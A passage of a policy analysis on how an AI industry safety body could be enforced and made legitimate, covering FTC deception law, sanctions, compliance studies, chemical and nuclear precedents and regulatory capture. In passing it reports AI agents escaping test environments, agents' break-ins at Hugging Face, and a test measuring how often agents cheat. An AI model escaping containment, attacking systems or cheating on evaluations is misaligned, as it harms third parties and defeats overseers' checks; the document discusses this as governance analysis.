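Companies would need a law that authorises a joint slowdown and names a public official to approve its terms and end it. The closest existing tool is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate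 medical supplies. Congress designed it mainly to help companies produce more in an emergency, so using it to slow development would stretch its purpose considerably.

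## Making members comply

A developer can help write a rule, agree to an audit, report its incidents and still break the rule when following it becomes expensive. FINRA can put a broker out of business for breaking its rules. An AI industry body without statutory backing has to rely on those the developer needs, such as customers, insurers and governments, to penalize violations.

### Means of enforcement

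| Means | What it costs the developer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Reputation, staff, some customers | Somebody outside who can see the breach and is free to publish it |
| Expulsion | The benefits of membership | Benefits worth keeping, and a body that can survive without the member |
| Contracts with customers and cloud providers | Sales or computing power | A precise clause, and a real alternative supplier or client |
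| Insurance | Higher premiums or no cover | Insurers with good data, and developers that need the cover |
| Public procurement | Government sales | A government that wants the rule kept and can buy elsewhere |
| Deception law | A court or agency order, sometimes money | A specific public claim that misled people |
| Statute | Fines or a blocked release | A legislature that acts and a regulator with enough staff |

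Publicity is the easiest of these to use, and Congress can add to it by holding hearings. From 3 January 2027, the new Democratic majorities can subpoena witnesses. Hendrix and Jackson keep a list of the technology investigations that members of Congress say they want (*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). But the first hearing embarrasses a company most. If AI agents get out of their test environments every month, the press may barely cover the tenth disclosure.

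A careless developer becomes more dangerous if expulsion from a safety body cuts it off from early warnings of attacks, which are probably the most valuable thing the body gives its members. The body would do better to take away the expelled developer's vote, seal of approval and accredited auditor, but keep sending it the warnings.

A hospital or bank can write a standard into its contract with a developer and claim a refund if the developer breaks it. Each customer decides this alone, so there is much less antitrust risk than in a joint boycott. Cloud companies could do the same and have more leverage, but cutting off a developer they have invested in would damage their own investment. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC examined these partnerships in 2024 (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over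 Consumer Risks*).

Government buyers can be just as unreliable, because a purchasing rule enforces whatever the buyer wants, which may be fewer safeguards. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to shut Anthropic out of its supply chain because the company would not lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### How a public promise can become enforceable

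Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC can use this ban against a company that breaks a promise no law required it to make.

A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do. The FTC (2016) restated this test from its 1983 policy statement. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also does not have to prove actual injury, as the advertisers' trade association ANA (2025) tells its members. The 1983 statement lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices the FTC has found deceptive.

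Suppose a company that signed the Joint Commitment has not hired an external auditor by the deadline of 31 December. Whether the FTC has a good case depends on what the company told its customers:

- If its sales brochure tells hospitals that an independent auditor checks its models, the FTC has a strong case. The claim is specific and false, and a hospital would care about it.
- If the company only signed the document at the White House and never mentioned it to customers, the FTC would have to show that the promise reached them and affected their choices. That is much harder.
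- If the company advertises "robust internal controls", the FTC would first have to establish what the phrase promised. A court might treat it as an ordinary boast.

A broken promise is also not necessarily deceptive. The company may have intended to hire an auditor and failed to find one in time. The case for deception is stronger if the company decided in November not to hire one and left the promise on its website.

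An industry body can make this law more useful by having members state exactly how they comply on their product pages and in their contracts. A member that breaks the rule has then probably misled its customers too. The drawback is that members' lawyers will advise them to promise less.

#### What the FTC can and cannot collect

When a company first makes a deceptive statement, the FTC can order it to stop or ask a court for an injunction, but generally cannot fine it. Exceptions include conduct that also breaks a more specific rule or statute, such as the children's privacy law, and practices that the company knew the FTC had found unlawful in an earlier case.

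The FTC used to get around this by asking courts to make companies repay their customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section of the Act the agency relied on does not allow it to obtain restitution or the company's profits, as the law firm Revision Legal explains. The FTC can still seek compensation for consumers, but the process is slower. It must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

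Most companies settle before then. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users about whether their messages disappeared. It accepted twenty years of outside monitoring and paid nothing. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2017), found that companies paid no money in most of the FTC's privacy cases.

Financial penalties begin with the second breach. Once a company is under an order, each violation can cost it about $53,000 at 2025 rates, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A single breach that lasted a year would cost at most about $19 million, but the FTC can also count violations by the number of people affected. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* gives the largest example, the $5 billion penalty against Facebook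 for breaking an earlier order.

An order can also require outside assessments, which might be more useful than a fine. The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to have an independent assessor review its privacy practices every two years. But the assessor reported that Facebook's controls were working during the period when the company knew that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. An order requiring an AI audit would need to specify what the auditor must check.

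#### States and investors

State consumer laws often allow penalties for a first violation. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of misleading people about how safe ChatGPT is for children and other vulnerable users. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* adds that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards. OpenAI has defended its protections for young users, and no court has ruled on the claims.

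The suits concern what OpenAI told parents, so they do not test whether a state can enforce a promise about catastrophic risk. But they show how severe a remedy a state might seek. Stopping the development of a class of models would be a much heavier sanction than anything in the Joint Commitment.

Securities law may be stronger still. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and a company with public shareholders can be liable if it misleads them about a material risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek a fine for a first offence, and investors can sue. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for telling investors that misuse of user data was a hypothetical risk when it knew of a real case. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus already warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such warnings protect the company from some lawsuits, but they would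 not excuse a false statement that an auditor had approved its safeguards.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, one day after the White House signing, that it was investigating AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The accord did not prompt the inquiry, which had already been under way for months, according to a report relayed by Keith.

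On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what their models did.

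On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) adds that Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no legal action and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also covers METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Being included could make evaluators more careful, or make them reluctant to take on incident reviews.

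Deception law is a poor fit for the agents' break-ins because Hugging Face did not rely on a promise from OpenAI. The FTC might do better with Section 5's ban on unfair practices, which covers those that cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that companies must answer for harm from their chatbots. According to Infobae, he told Reuters that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he can prove that, it would be harder for a company to blame the model.

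The inquiry also depends on politics. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in 2025, and in early December 2026 only two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans (Reuters, carried by Boursorama as *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*). Ferguson also helps lead the White House task force, so he can credibly threaten a company that misses one of the Joint Commitment's deadlines. But if companies believe the White House decides whom the FTC pursues, they have more reason to stay on good terms with the president than to keep their promises. Anthropic told investors it expects to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny.

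### How well companies kept earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments of 2023. It broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

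The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, got 13%. Some of the answers to single questions are more telling:

- Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for protecting their model weights.
- Eight got none for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although a reward works only if people know about it.
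- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.
- Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.
- All 16 got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a government-run consortium.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. This is weak evidence that membership improved their conduct, because the Forum admits only companies that build frontier models, and the commitments were written for such companies. Its members are also mostly rich and were among the first to sign. Early signing alone does not explain the gap, since Inflection signed just as early without joining the Forum and scored 37%.

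#### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and four more joined them later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published something. xAI published a draft by the February 2025 deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The companies had mostly kept their promise to write a framework. But most of the frameworks gave no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify a capability at which the company would stop development, so they largely left out the promised commitments that might have stopped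 a product.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies on their conduct more generally. For the December 2025 grades, eight outside experts assessed companies using evidence the institute had collected on 35 indicators from public material and a company survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind received C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received D. Alibaba came last with D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

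The Index relies more on judgment than the yes-or-no study does, which leaves more room for disagreement. An expert who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will grade a vague plan more harshly than an expert who doesn't.

| Assessment | What it measured | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 | 13% to 83% |
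| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Quality of the safety frameworks | 12 | 8% to 35% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety practices, as judged by experts | 8 | D− to C+ |

OpenAI could do well in the first assessment and badly in the second because the first measured whether it had done what it promised, while the second measured the quality of its framework.

#### What public documents miss

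A zero in Wang and colleagues' study means that they found no public proof that a company protected its weights, not that the weights were unprotected. Some secrecy about security is sensible. But the researchers point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures they looked for, so the others could probably have revealed more without helping thieves.

An enforcer worries more about the opposite error, where a company can get a point for a policy that its staff ignore. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Only someone with access to a company's logs and staff could establish whether a written policy changed anything.

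Scores also treat unequal things as equal. A company that met every condition except the three on weight security would score 90%, even though someone could still steal its model. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the 16 had no models that produce either and so had nothing to label.

Finally, the study cannot show what the promises achieved. Companies were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before July 2023, and all 16 reported what their models could do, which they also have a commercial reason to advertise. Measuring whether the White House promises changed their behaviour would have required a record of what each company did before it signed. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment could still publish such a record before their January deadlines.

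### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. This was the clearest promise of its kind by a leading developer. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework with a version that omitted the promise.

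The company now says it would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. It does not promise to stop if a rival is close behind. It also separated the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It had hoped its example would lead others to adopt similar limits and governments to require them, but this had mostly not happened. It also argued that tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was below a danger threshold, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards its old policy called for.

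These reasons are serious, since a four-month pause that lets a less careful rival take the lead could easily do more harm than good. But the race was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

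The case also shows how the compliance scores can mislead. Anthropic's current policy is easier to keep than the old one, so the company could score better because it promised less. A standards body should keep every earlier version of a member's commitments and report what the member removed. It could also require notice, perhaps six months, before a member weakens a commitment. Such notice would at least have given rivals and legislators time to respond while Anthropic's promise was still in force.

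Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models since then. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that their leaders cited their recent voluntary pauses in testing and releases when they asked for stricter rules on 30 November. So a company may pause without having promised to, but nobody could have forced these two to keep the pauses in place.

### What happened in the chemical industry

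The chemical industry tried rules without sanctions long before AI developers did. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared for the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents, transport and other subjects. In its early years the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association does not appear to have expelled any member for poor results.

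King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 American facilities between 1987 and 1996. To make the comparison fair, they estimated how much each facility would be expected to emit given its size and type of business. They then measured how far it was above or below that figure and how quickly it improved.

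Members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. The programme had also attracted a disproportionate number of companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox concluded that such a scheme has difficulty working without explicit sanctions, because a poor performer can benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner equipment.

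Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this. One found that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. The other found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds.

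The two results are fairly consistent, because an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution harms its neighbours. If AI is similar, an industry body can expect members to follow rules against the theft of their weights much more readily than rules that protect the public from a released model. The association added more pressure from the mid-2000s by requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

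### Nuclear power's peer reviews

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The accident had shown them that one badly run reactor could turn the public against all the others. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

INPO reviews each plant about every two years. A team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends around two weeks there, watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and gives the plant a grade. INPO keeps the report confidential, which encourages staff to talk openly. But Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account, describes how INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every plant's grade at an annual meeting. Executives found this much harder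 to ignore than a critical report seen only within their own company.

The companies face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The government requires operators to carry the kind of insurance that their joint insurer provides, and that insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under a federal law on nuclear liability, every operator can also have to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor towards the damages from a serious accident anywhere, so each company has a financial interest in how well the others run their plants.

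INPO knew the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in detail and had criticised its management for years, but this had little effect until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used its power to close the plant. The NRC did so in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its top executives soon left.

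Unplanned automatic shutdowns of American reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but there was no group of reactors outside the scheme to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in time. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

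### Which conditions AI shares

| Condition | Chemicals, 1990s | US nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Yes | Yes, including financially | Yes, in reputation |
| Outsiders inspect members | No requirement | About every two years | Only some developers, on agreed terms |
| Peers see who performs badly | Little | Yes | No common grades |
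| An insurer rewards good results | No | Yes | Not in any established way |
| A regulator can stop operations on safety grounds | In some cases | Yes | In the EU; no general US power |
| Members can leave and carry on | Yes | Not in practice | Yes |
| Members compete for the same customers | Yes | Hardly, in INPO's early years | Intensely |

Frontier AI developers, like chemical and nuclear power companies, fear that one company's failure could discredit the whole industry. On most of the other conditions, frontier AI looks more like the chemical industry in the 1990s than nuclear power. The small number of developers helps, since six chief executives can easily meet and see one another's grades.

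Competition may be the hardest difference to remove. In the 1980s most electricity companies had a local monopoly and could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, so they lost little by showing another company how to run a reactor. An AI developer that spends three months on repairs may lose its customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival would learn valuable secrets. AI reviews would therefore need full-time inspectors who work for no developer. This would make the reviews more expensive and give up some of the expertise that INPO borrows from its members.

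The other missing conditions are easier to supply. Next year, a body could give members comparable grades and show the grades to all the chief executives. Developers could also set up a joint insurance fund that charges careless members more, although they would need far better data on AI accidents to set the premiums. Only legislators can give a regulator the power to close something down.

### When a sanction deters

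Suppose a company cares only about money. A sanction deters it from breaking a rule if

*p* × *S* > *G*,

where *S* is the size of the sanction, *p* is the chance that the company actually suffers it, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

The chance that a breach is punished, *p*, is smaller than the chance that it is noticed. If there is a 60% chance that somebody notices the breach, a 70% chance that they can then prove it, and a 70% chance that the responsible body then decides to punish it, *p* is about 30%.

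In one hypothetical breach, a developer saves $200,000 of engineers' time by leaving a jailbreak open past its thirty-day deadline. In another, it skips a required test, launches three months early and earns an extra $300 million. All the amounts in the table are illustrative, except California's maximum fine and the European percentage.

| Sanction | Size | Expected cost at 30% | Deters the late fix? | Deters the early launch? |
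|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal costs of an FTC case that ends without a fine | $3 million | $0.9 million | Yes | No |
| California's maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | Yes | No |
| Customers who leave after bad publicity | $50 million | $15 million | Yes | No |
| European fine of 3% on turnover of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | $360 million | Yes | Yes |

Fairly weak sanctions can therefore make companies keep records, meet deadlines and correct faults that are cheap to fix. To deter the early launch, the sanction would have to exceed $300 million divided by 0.3, or $1 billion. No industry body is likely to persuade its members to agree to a sanction that large.

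The body could instead raise *p*, the chance of punishment. If an embedded evaluator sees every launch decision and the body must act on the evaluator's reports, *p* might rise to 90%. The necessary sanction would then fall to about $333 million, a third of what the body would need with weak detection. Members that refuse large fines may accept more inspectors.

A suspension can work better than a fine because its cost grows with the value of the product, so the body does not have to estimate the profit from a violation. Suppose the penalty for launching three months early is six months off the market, and each month is worth about the same. The company stands to lose twice what it gained, so the suspension deters it whenever *p* is above one half. Cloud companies or a regulator could enforce a suspension of a closed model, but a suspension would not affect weights that people have already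 downloaded.

Delay weakens all of these sanctions. If the company expects the European fine in five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine's expected cost falls from $360 million to about $224 million in today's money, and launching early is profitable again. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine.

Companies do not decide everything this way. Engineers may refuse to skip a test, and an executive may dread a hearing more than a fine that shareholders will pay. These motives probably explain much of the compliance Wang and colleagues found, since the 2023 commitments carried no penalty. But they tend to be weakest when a rival is about to launch and the whole company wants to release its own model.

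The formula fails for the worst outcomes. A developer worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. Somebody therefore needs the power to stop a model before it causes harm on that scale.

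## Judging whether the body is legitimate

Companies agree to an industry body's rules when they join, but its power to stop models also affects rival developers, the hospitals and banks that use the models, and anyone an accident might harm, none of whom agreed to it. A private body can't point to elections, as a legislature can, so it needs another way to justify its rules to them.

### Three grounds for authority

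The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from giving people a say in the rules that affect them, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure is open, fair and accountable. She argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, but that a corrupt or biased procedure damages confidence in both the participation and the results.

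Procedure matters especially for frontier AI because results are hard to judge. Most people would expect a year without a catastrophe whether or not the body existed, so such a year is little evidence that the body works. The table lists questions an outsider can ask about each of the three grounds.

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Votes: who can pass or block a rule? | The founders | No small group of companies can do either |
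| Seats: who takes part? | Developers' staff | Smaller rivals, customers and public-interest groups also have votes |
| Funding: who pays? | Companies that can stop paying after a decision they dislike | Payers commit for several years and cannot withdraw early |
| Minutes: what does the body publish? | The finished rule | Drafts, objections, votes and reasons |
| Appeal: who hears a complaint? | The board that made the decision | A panel independent of the members, open to outsiders |
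| Conflicts: who gains from the decision? | Nobody has to say | Decision-makers declare their interests and step aside when necessary |
| Results: what has changed? | A count of papers and members | A measured change, compared with earlier years and with non-members |

Control of a board depends on how many votes a rule needs as well as who holds the seats. Suppose a board has seven outsiders and five industry members. If a rule needs a simple majority of seven, the outsiders can pass it alone. If it needs nine votes, they also need two industry members, so the industry can block any rule despite holding a minority of seats. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that outsiders can also change through "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire new interests and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

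For funding, the think tank proposes splitting the work. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Separate public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This seems practical because the body would need neutral money mainly for writing definitions, which costs much less than testing.

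Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid, because few people understand frontier models and most of them have worked with the developers. According to 李, the people being discussed as scientific advisers to SAFA include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both are qualified, but SAFA would accredit evaluators like METR and write rules for OpenAI, so it would need to settle in advance which decisions such advisers could take part in.

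A body that only publishes advice does not need good answers to every question, because companies can ignore it. A body that accredits auditors, or whose tests are required by cloud companies, can cause outsiders to lose business, so it should give outsiders votes and an independent appeal process. A body that could keep a model off the market should also answer to a public authority.

### The critics

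In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez explains his accusation of a cartel. He objects to a few dominant companies writing safety rules for the world while deciding how fast the technology advances. He compares their plan to credit rating. In 1975 the SEC recognised three agencies whose ratings would count under its rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The agencies took their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

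The history is a little more complicated than that, since the SEC recognised four more agencies and mergers then brought the number back to three. But the comparison is useful because SAFA could share some of the rating agencies' features without sharing all of them. It could have evaluators paid by the companies they judge, and no published way for others to qualify. It would not have the government approval that made the rating agencies so hard to avoid. Gomez's warning would therefore apply much more strongly if a law ever required SAFA's accreditation.

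Gomez also cites the exemption from competition rules that European carmakers obtained in 1985. The carmakers argued that they needed to control who sold and serviced their cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. An AI company could use the same argument to justify controlling who may host or modify its models.

Cohere has a commercial interest in this dispute because distrust of American laboratories helps it sell models that governments and companies can run under their own control. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports a merger agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha that values the combined company at about $20 billion. That interest doesn't make Gomez wrong, and people who don't share it have made similar complaints. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports that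 Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also called the policy the big companies want "cartel-like".

Gomez's view on who should write the rules now is less clear. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he expects solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. He also praised President Trump for opposing calls for self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump signed the Joint Commitment, which relies on self-regulation.

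Broadband Breakfast reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, in its September paper, shares Gomez's worry about rules that protect established companies, which the center calls "regulatory moats". The center's warning about civil rights is a separate complaint.

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, earlier helped show that Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes. Tests for hacking or biological weapons would not find such bias. A model could pass every test SAFA is likely to write and still reject qualified job applicants because of their race. A body can reasonably concentrate on catastrophes if other laws cover discrimination, but it should then say that a model passed those tests, not that it is "safe". If it wants to call models safe, it needs civil rights experts who have votes and money to run their own tests.

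Bill Gates thinks private rules are too weak, whatever they cover. In an interview broadcast on 27 September, he called for Congress to require safeguards and monitoring, and said that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough", according to NDTV's *'Self-regulation Is Not Enough'*. His claim is exaggerated, because Mark Zuckerberg opposes any common body, public or private, but it is true of OpenAI, which wants a federal regulator as well as SAFA.

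Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global affairs, predicts that the public will not tolerate companies "marking your own homework" for another ten or twenty years (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He sees the cancellation of many American data centre projects as an early sign of revolt. He wants basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody, though not necessarily tests before release.

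Clegg's argument is about whether people will accept private rules, which is different from whether they should. People might accept a bad body because it has a reassuring name, or reject a good one because they dislike data centres. He also criticises public rules, calling the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because legislators added generative AI to a bill designed before ChatGPT.

### What the defenders can answer

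Supporters of an industry body can reply that governments lack the expertise to do better. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too small to assess models systematically. But he concludes that the government should make vetting compulsory. Companies could also lend their engineers to a body without controlling its votes, so the need for expertise is a good reason to include developers but a much weaker reason to exclude everyone else.

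The Federation of American Scientists finds that rules without legal force are often quick to draft and apply, but may reveal little about how companies wrote them or whether anyone follows them. A body can keep most of that speed by letting its technical staff adopt urgent tests that lapse after six months unless the full board approves them. It can also publish votes and interests with very little delay.

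Defenders can also fairly ask critics to compare SAFA with the practical alternative, which may be that each company sets its own rules until Congress passes a law. Even Sam Altman told the G7 leaders in June, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The absence of a law justifies a temporary arrangement more easily than a permanent one, and it is no excuse if SAFA's founders lobby against the law that would replace it.

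Finally, SAFA might admit other developers later, but this helps only if they can change what the founders decided. Otherwise, a developer that joins in 2028 can vote on new rules but has to follow old ones it never voted on. SAFA could reopen its main thresholds for a vote whenever membership grows by, say, a third.

### How to recognise capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who use roughly this definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), expect anyone alleging capture to show what the public interest required, how the rule departed from it, and what the industry did to cause this. A rule that companies like is not necessarily a result of capture, since the same rule can also serve the public, as aviation safety rules benefit both airlines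 and passengers.

The word "capture" fits SAFA awkwardly because its founders would control it from the start. Capture in the usual sense would occur if a public agency later adopted SAFA's rules without checking them. But the evidence used to identify capture can also show whether a private standard serves its authors.

One sign that the body may be serving its founders is a safety threshold that none of their models reach. Suppose the founders' best models score 62, 65 and 68 on a test of dangerous ability, and the body sets the limit at 70. Serious danger may begin at 70, or the founders may have chosen that number because their models fall below it. A written reason for the limit, dated before anyone saw the scores, would help show which explanation is right.

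Another sign is a cost that only large companies can afford. A $1 million audit is 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 million, but 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. Some fixed costs are unavoidable, because testing a dangerous model costs a small company almost as much as a large one. The body should be able to explain why a cheaper test would miss the danger, and it could pay for the test when a small developer cannot.

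A standard can combine a lax threshold with an expensive audit. The audit keeps small rivals out, while the threshold lets the large companies carry on as before. Critics can therefore accuse an industry of wanting both weak rules and burdensome ones without contradicting themselves.

Before adopting a rule, the body could apply it to models already on the market. Suppose SAFA proposed that agents may cheat in no more than 10% of test runs. On the Gray Swan test described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would pass at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail at 62.8%. If Google voted for the rule and held back its next model until it complied, that would be good evidence against capture. If SAFA raised the limit to 65% after Google saw the draft, outsiders would have reason to suspect capture. xAI's Grok 4.7 would also fail the original limit, but that alone would not show that the rule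 was unfair to xAI.

Other evidence against capture would include a published finding against a founder, a rule changed because of an outsider's objection, and small developers passing at a cost they can afford. Such evidence is stronger when the founders lose something as a result.

AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* takes safeguards from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, such as separating public from private interests and setting binding rules on contact between officials and companies. Complete separation would be harder for AI than for tobacco, because governments can buy and test cigarettes but need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Officials could still publish their meetings with SAFA and wait a few years before taking jobs with its members.

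### Rules for people in other countries

An American body can control what its members sell abroad. If SAFA's founders agree that their models should refuse certain security questions, a bank in Nairobi gets the same refusals as one in New York, and neither bank has a vote. The Nairobi bank is not much worse off than before, because a single American company already decides what the model refuses. It might be better off if SAFA publishes its reasons and hears complaints from abroad.

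SAFA cannot directly bind developers outside the United States. But if American cloud companies required its test, a French or Indian developer that needed access to their customers would have the same strong claim to a vote and an appeal as an American rival.

Adding a federal supervisor makes the body more accountable to Americans but may make foreigners trust it less. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic barred every foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen employees, from using its newest models. Observer reports that many companies and governments worried about dependence then contacted Cohere. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded arbiter. It would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

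Governments are starting to claim oversight of frontier AI for themselves. Stan reports that on 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that elected governments must shape AI's future. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency next year. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before that, so SAFA could soon have a public competitor.

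The Brookings commentary suggests accepting the companies' offer to help write international standards, provided that civil society takes part, governments oversee the process and somebody enforces the result. (Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.) One of the commentary's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force has about 40 members, but its standards reach more than 200 countries and territories, because banks avoid places on its blacklist. A small group can therefore enforce standards worldwide without giving everyone a say in them.

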